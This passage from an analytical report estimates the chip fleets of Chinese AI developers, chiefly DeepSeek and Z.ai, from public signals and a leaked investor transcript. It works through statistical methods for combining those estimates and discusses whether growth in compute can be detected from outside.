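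Z.ai's reopening allows a rough estimate of how much its serving capacity grew. *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that Z.ai's token volume rose more than 40-fold from the start of the year to late August, while the cost of serving a token fell by 80%. Its total serving cost therefore rose about eightfold. If a chip-hour cost the same throughout, Z.ai had about eight times as many chips serving users by late August. Software probably accounts for some of the fall in cost, since Z.ai says it tripled performance on the same hardware, but software alone can't explain a 40-fold increase in volume.

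Moving chips from training probably doesn't explain most of the increase. Z.ai's R&D spending in the first half of 2026 was 34% higher than a year earlier, although that figure includes salaries and doesn't cover July and August. Z.ai also says it serves models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, which fits a large expansion.

The accounts suggest that the cluster was much smaller, or only partly in use, for most of the half year. Z.ai's API business had revenue of about $123 million and a gross margin of 24.6%, so its costs were about $93 million. Spread over 100,000 chips for six months, that is 21 cents per chip-hour, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.17 for an H100. At an assumed $1 an hour, $93 million would have paid for an average of about 21,000 chips.

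## How do the signals combine, and can they reveal a sudden gain in compute?

Estimates of a developer's fleet from training runs, test scores and token volumes may differ by a factor of ten. An ordinary average gives too much weight to the largest estimate. The average of 10,000 and 100,000 chips is 55,000, which is 5.5 times the lower estimate but more than half the higher one. Since the errors are multiplicative, it is better to average the logarithms, which gives about 32,000 chips, a factor of 3.2 from each estimate.

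### Weighting the estimates

Some estimates also deserve more trust than others. Let *x*ᵢ be the base-10 logarithm of an estimate and *h*ᵢ the logarithm of its 90% error factor, so that an estimate good to within a factor of 3 has *h* = 0.48. If the errors are independent, the best combination is

*x* = Σ(*x*ᵢ / *h*ᵢ²) / Σ(1 / *h*ᵢ²)

and the combined error is *h* = 1 / √Σ(1 / *h*ᵢ²). Here is an example with invented numbers:

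| Basis of the estimate | Fleet (H100-equivalents) | 90% error factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80,000 | 5 | 22% |
| Training run | 30,000 | 4 | 30% |
| Token volume | 20,000 | 3 | 48% |

The combined estimate is 31,000 chips, with a range of 14,000 to 66,000, or a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. It is noticeably more precise than the best single estimate.

But the errors are rarely independent. Suppose the analyst assumes the developer's engineers are average, but they are unusually good. They then reach a given score with less compute, keep their chips busier during training and get more tokens out of each chip. All three estimates are too high, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

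To allow for this, the analyst can split each error into a shared part, *c*, and a part of its own, *d*ᵢ, with *h*ᵢ² = *c*² + *d*ᵢ². The weights then depend only on the *d*ᵢ, and the combined error is

*h* = √(1 / Σ(1 / *d*ᵢ²) + *c*²)

If the shared assumption could be wrong by a factor of 2.5, the combined estimate becomes 26,000 chips, accurate to within a factor of 2.8 (9,300 to 74,000). The three estimates together are then barely better than the one from token volume alone. Adding more estimates that rest on the same assumption would never bring the error below a factor of 2.5.

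Some shared assumptions cause errors that partly cancel when estimates are combined. An estimate from a training run divides by the share of the fleet used for R&D, and an estimate from token volume divides by the share that serves users. If the analyst assumes an even split but 80% of the chips serve users, the first estimate is too low by a factor of 2.5 and the second is too high by a factor of 1.6. Their geometric mean is only 20% too low. Having one estimate of each kind is therefore useful, even if one is poor.

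A disclosed minimum should set a lower bound on the estimate rather than be averaged with the other estimates. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so its fleet then was at least that large, and any part of the estimated range below that number can be dropped.

### The leaked figure for DeepSeek's fleet

DeepSeek is a useful test because a figure for its total fleet has become public, though not from the company. On July 22, 2026, a purported transcript of Liang Wenfeng's May meeting with investors began to circulate online. According to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the transcript put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang also reportedly said that DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to those of the leading US companies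 with about a twentieth of their compute.

Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the document. Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. His frustration is some evidence that the document is real. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, say an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed both the meeting and the content. The transcript is probably genuine, but it records a founder speaking from memory to investors whose money would buy more chips.

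Accounts of Liang Wenfeng's financing meeting also differ on points that matter for an estimate. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives the fleet as 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, while Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* describes them as H100s. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, annotates a version that Tencent's news service edited into 118 remarks. Its section on compute includes the twentieth remark but no fleet figure. In one remark there, Liang gives three figures for how far China is behind the United States (6 to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and two years), but Zhang reports only the second.

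We can answer the first of these questions from DeepSeek's published models. If "H-series" meant H20s, 20,000 chips would have the training capacity of only 3,000 H100s, and the equivalent of fewer than 1,500 H100s would have been in place before the spring deliveries. Pre-training V4-Pro and V4-Flash took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 476,000 H800-days at 30% utilization. The equivalent of 1,500 H100s would have needed more than ten months for that, even with no chips used for experiments or customers. The 20,000 figure is much more plausible if the chips were H100s or H800s, because 10,000 of them could have completed both runs in about seven weeks.

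It is harder to tell whether the 20,000 figure includes Huawei's chips. By ChinaTalk's reading of the transcript, Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, but it may not have delivered them. Liang reportedly equated them to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, which match about 9,000 H100s in peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, which would make them equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. If the 20,000 figure excludes them, DeepSeek would have 28,000 or 29,000 H100-equivalents once they were delivered.

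The claim about a twentieth of US compute fits OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, but not the fleets of 2026. Twenty times the 20,000 chips Liang reportedly gave for DeepSeek is 400,000. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts, which could run about 430,000 H100s, but a year later it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Liang may have been comparing DeepSeek with the American companies when they reached similar results, which was 12 to 18 months earlier by one of his own figures. Dividing OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 by 20 would give DeepSeek 85,000 chips, about four times Liang's reported number.

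### The guess of 50,000 chips

The best-known earlier figure is much larger. ChinaTalk's late-2024 introduction to Yu's interview with Liang cited the "best guess" of Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips, with access to the clusters of its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. The number spread widely in early 2025, when R1 made DeepSeek famous.

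Until then, the public figure was about 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. High-Flyer had put them in a 1-billion-yuan supercomputer called Firefly II, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). ChinaTalk described Patel's number as "orders of magnitude" more compute. But an A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so Patel's number would be about 16 times as much compute even if every Hopper were an H100.

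If most of DeepSeek's 20,000 H-equivalents arrived in the spring of 2026, it had fewer than 10,000 before then, so it can't have had 50,000 in 2024 unless it lost most of them. The two figures are compatible if most of the Hoppers were H20s, since 50,000 H20s can do as much arithmetic as 7,500 H100s. Patel may also have guessed too high or counted chips that High-Flyer kept for trading. Or Liang may have left out chips that DeepSeek rents or would rather not discuss. According to ChinaTalk, he told investors that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips."

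### What the public signals suggested at each date

The table below applies the methods from earlier sections, assuming that R&D and serving each take half of the fleet and that final runs take 10–20% of R&D compute. The scores are today's index values, which nobody had in early 2025.

| Signal | Fleet implied, early 2025 | Fleet implied, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, assuming equal efficiency | 116,000–232,000 | 58,000–115,000 |
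| Published or calculated training run | 3,200–6,400 | 13,000–26,000 |
| Token volume and price, assuming sale at cost | 23,000 | No published volume |
| Chips serving users | 3,600–4,400 | 2,700–14,000 |
| Guess or leaked figure | 50,000 | 20,000 |

For early 2025, the score row compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1-405B and gives an estimate more than 20 times what DeepSeek's own training figures imply. The estimate from prices is about five times too high because DeepSeek's markup was large. The training run and the accounts for one day of serving each imply roughly 4,000 chips. Neither supports 50,000, but both estimates depend on the assumed shares, and DeepSeek's actual shares may have been quite different.

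For spring 2026, the score row compares V4-Pro with GPT-5. GPT-5 was much more efficient than Llama, so this comparison overestimated DeepSeek's chips by less than the one a year earlier. An analyst who relied on scores would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek's fleet had halved, when its training runs had grown about fourfold.

The serving estimate for 2026 uses Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's range of 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day and their estimate of how much an Ascend chip can process. It is probably low because it leaves out the free chatbot. The weighted combination of the training and serving estimates is 12,000 chips, with a range of 5,100 to 29,000, assuming an error factor of 3 for training and 4 for serving.

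The leaked figure of 20,000 lies inside that range. The two aren't quite comparable, because the training estimate is an average over the year before V4, while Liang's figure is for one date after a large delivery. His account implies that the average for the year was below about 12,000. The combined estimate is close to that, but the range is so wide that the close match is mostly luck. Even without the leak, the method correctly put DeepSeek's total at roughly ten thousand chips rather than a hundred thousand.

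### How large must a gain be to show?

Growth in a developer's computing power is easier to detect than the total is to measure, because some of the error cancels. Suppose an analyst assumes that a developer's engineers are ordinary when they are really twice as good. The estimates for March and September are then too high by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still right.

In the invented example, the estimate from token volume had a total error factor of 3, of which a factor of 2.5 was shared. If the analyst treated all the errors in two such estimates as independent, the second would have to be 4.7 times the first to show growth with confidence. If the shared errors cancel, 2.4 times is enough, but a doubling would still be too small to distinguish from error. The shared errors don't fully cancel if the developer changes its software, its chips or its mix of traffic between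 the two dates, and these often change together.

Growth in compute is harder to detect from scores. Doubling the training compute adds about 2.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is roughly the uncertainty in a single model's score. Better algorithms would bring the same gain in under five months if *g* is 6. A tenfold increase in compute adds only about as much as 15 months of algorithmic progress at that rate.

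### Signals and causes

A developer's models or service can suddenly improve for reasons other than new chips. The table shows which signals each cause should produce. "Better algorithms" includes better serving software, and "subsidy" means money used to lower prices, because a subsidy spent on hardware is a way to get new chips.

| Signal | New chips | Better algorithms | Distillation | Subsidy | Does it separate new chips from the rest? |
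|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| More active parameters × training tokens | Yes | Slightly | No | No | **Yes** |
| More large training runs in a year | Yes | Slightly | No | No | **Yes** |
| Lower API price | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lower prices at independent hosts of the same model | No | Yes, if published | No | No | **Yes**, by pointing to algorithms |
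| Higher token volume at the same output speed | Yes | Yes | No | Only if chips were idle | Partly |
| Limits eased while volume rises | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Gains mainly in the skills that a teacher model is known for | No | No | Yes | No | Partly, by pointing to distillation |

The amount of pre-training is the best single signal, because better algorithms and distillation let a developer reach a given score with less computation but don't increase the computation available to it. In the version that Wu annotates, Liang says that DeepSeek bases the size of its models on the resources it has and would train larger ones if it could. For such a company, a larger model suggests more chips. A developer can still train a larger model on the same chips by running them longer or raising utilization, so the number of large runs also matters. Four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year need four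 times the chip-days of one.

Subsidy and new chips have opposite effects on rationing. A subsidized price cut attracts users, so without more capacity the developer must tighten its limits or let its service slow down. If volume rises while limits ease, subsidy alone can't be the cause. Better software could be, and the throughput of independent hosts helps to determine whether it is.

The table leaves out chips that a developer moves from research to serving. Moving them slows training, so a rise in both serving and training within the same half year is the hardest combination to explain without a larger fleet.

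### DeepSeek from April to December 2026

By Liang's reported account, DeepSeek's fleet at least doubled between late March and late May. The public signals from those months didn't clearly show this growth. In April DeepSeek blamed a shortage of high-end compute for V4-Pro's limited throughput, according to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). By late May it had made its 75% discount permanent, but it could have done so either because it had new chips or because it wanted more users. V4's size didn't reflect the growth, because DeepSeek had pre-trained the model before most of the new chips arrived.

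An outsider without the transcript would have had good reason to think that DeepSeek's chip fleet had hardly grown that summer. V4-Flash's higher scores in July came from post-training alone, and the August price rise and peak surcharge suggest that demand had outgrown the capacity of DeepSeek's chips despite the deliveries.

A doubled fleet should eventually lead to a larger training run. But September's V4.1 Flash had about as many active parameters as V4-Flash and far fewer than V4-Pro, the model it replaced. DeepSeek may have used the new chips for serving, post-training or a run it hasn't finished. An outsider judging by active parameters alone would not have detected the doubling by December.

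Token volume is the only signal that clearly rose. Traffic to DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter, an imperfect guide to the company's own traffic, grew about 13-fold between August and early December. Even if better software had tripled each chip's throughput, the number of chips serving that traffic would have grown about fourfold. The September price cut probably explains some of the growth in traffic, although according to 李 and 温, Liang told investors that at DeepSeek's price level, even doubling the price would make little difference to the number of tokens customers use.

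This growth still didn't require a larger fleet than the one in the transcript. Serving the 155 trillion tokens a day that DeepSeek reported in October would take about 2,200 recent Nvidia cards or 5,100 Ascend 950DTs. That many Ascends is less than a third of the 16,000 that Huawei had reportedly allocated by May. DeepSeek could therefore have served the traffic with chips it already had or was about to receive.

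By December, the public record alone would have shown an outsider that DeepSeek's serving had grown severalfold since August, that the company was running production traffic on the 950DT, and that its newest model had not needed more active parameters. The public record would not have shown the size of the fleet or the spring deliveries, both of which the transcript had supplied five months earlier.

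### The plan for 160,000 Ascend chips

In September, Bloomberg reported a much larger expansion. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). If each chip equals half an H100 in computing power, they would equal 80,000 H100s, four times the fleet in the transcript.

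The 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips would still fill only part of the site, which DeepSeek has designed for about a gigawatt. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 chips in one of Huawei's earlier systems draw about 23 megawatts. If each 950DT draws a similar amount, 160,000 would need roughly 230 megawatts.

快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reports that shortages of high-end memory and other parts limit this year's output of 950DT chips to some hundreds of thousands. Huawei also has other customers to supply, so DeepSeek's order will arrive gradually and may take more than a year to fill. DeepSeek's measurements in December show that it is using some of these chips, but not how many.

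No public signal could have revealed the plan, because chips on order aren't yet running or training models. Once the chips are in use, they should be easy to detect. The October figures work out at about 30 billion tokens a day per Ascend card, most of them cache hits. At that rate, 160,000 cards could process 4,800 trillion tokens a day, 31 times the October volume. To use that capacity, DeepSeek would need far more users or much larger models that take more computing per token, and outsiders could see either change. The peak surcharge should also disappear, unless demand grows as fast as capacity.

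DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips only for serving, although 快科技 notes that Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind. But The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. The 950DT was due that same quarter, so he may have meant that chip, and DeepSeek may have changed its plans since.

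An order of chips for serving could also lead to a larger training run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham believe that DeepSeek still keeps its Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, and moving customers to Huawei's chips frees the Nvidia chips that had been serving them. An outsider who saw the larger run might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had bought more Nvidia hardware. If DeepSeek did train on Huawei's Ascend chips, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 to 100,000 of them, available for much of a year, could support a program on the scale of Kimi K3's.

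### Chips that leave no trace

These signals detect only the chips that a developer uses to serve customers or to train models it releases. If a developer divides its compute as OpenAI has, about 45% of its fleet is running experiments, generating data or training models it won't release. It could add thousands of chips to that part of the fleet without changing its prices, usage limits, token volume or the size of its next model.

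Liang's remarks suggest that DeepSeek's researchers don't need many chips for their early ideas. In The Lowdown's translation, he says that freely exploring new methods takes very few cards and that high-quality labeled data is the more pressing bottleneck. But he also told investors that DeepSeek would buy as many cards as it could at a reasonable price.

Research chips should eventually lead to better methods, so the causes in the table are not fully separate. A developer that doubles its research fleet may release a more efficient model a year later. An outsider will correctly attribute the improvement to better algorithms, but will not have counted the chips used to develop them.

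The signals would not reveal new chips that DeepSeek used only for research, because its customers would notice no change, but financial records would show the purchase. Liang reportedly said that if DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion this year, its procurement department would have done an awesome job. If he meant yuan, that is about $3 billion, enough to buy nearly 100,000 chips at an illustrative $30,000 each, or five times the reported fleet. A purchase that large would appear in the accounts DeepSeek must publish if it lists its shares.
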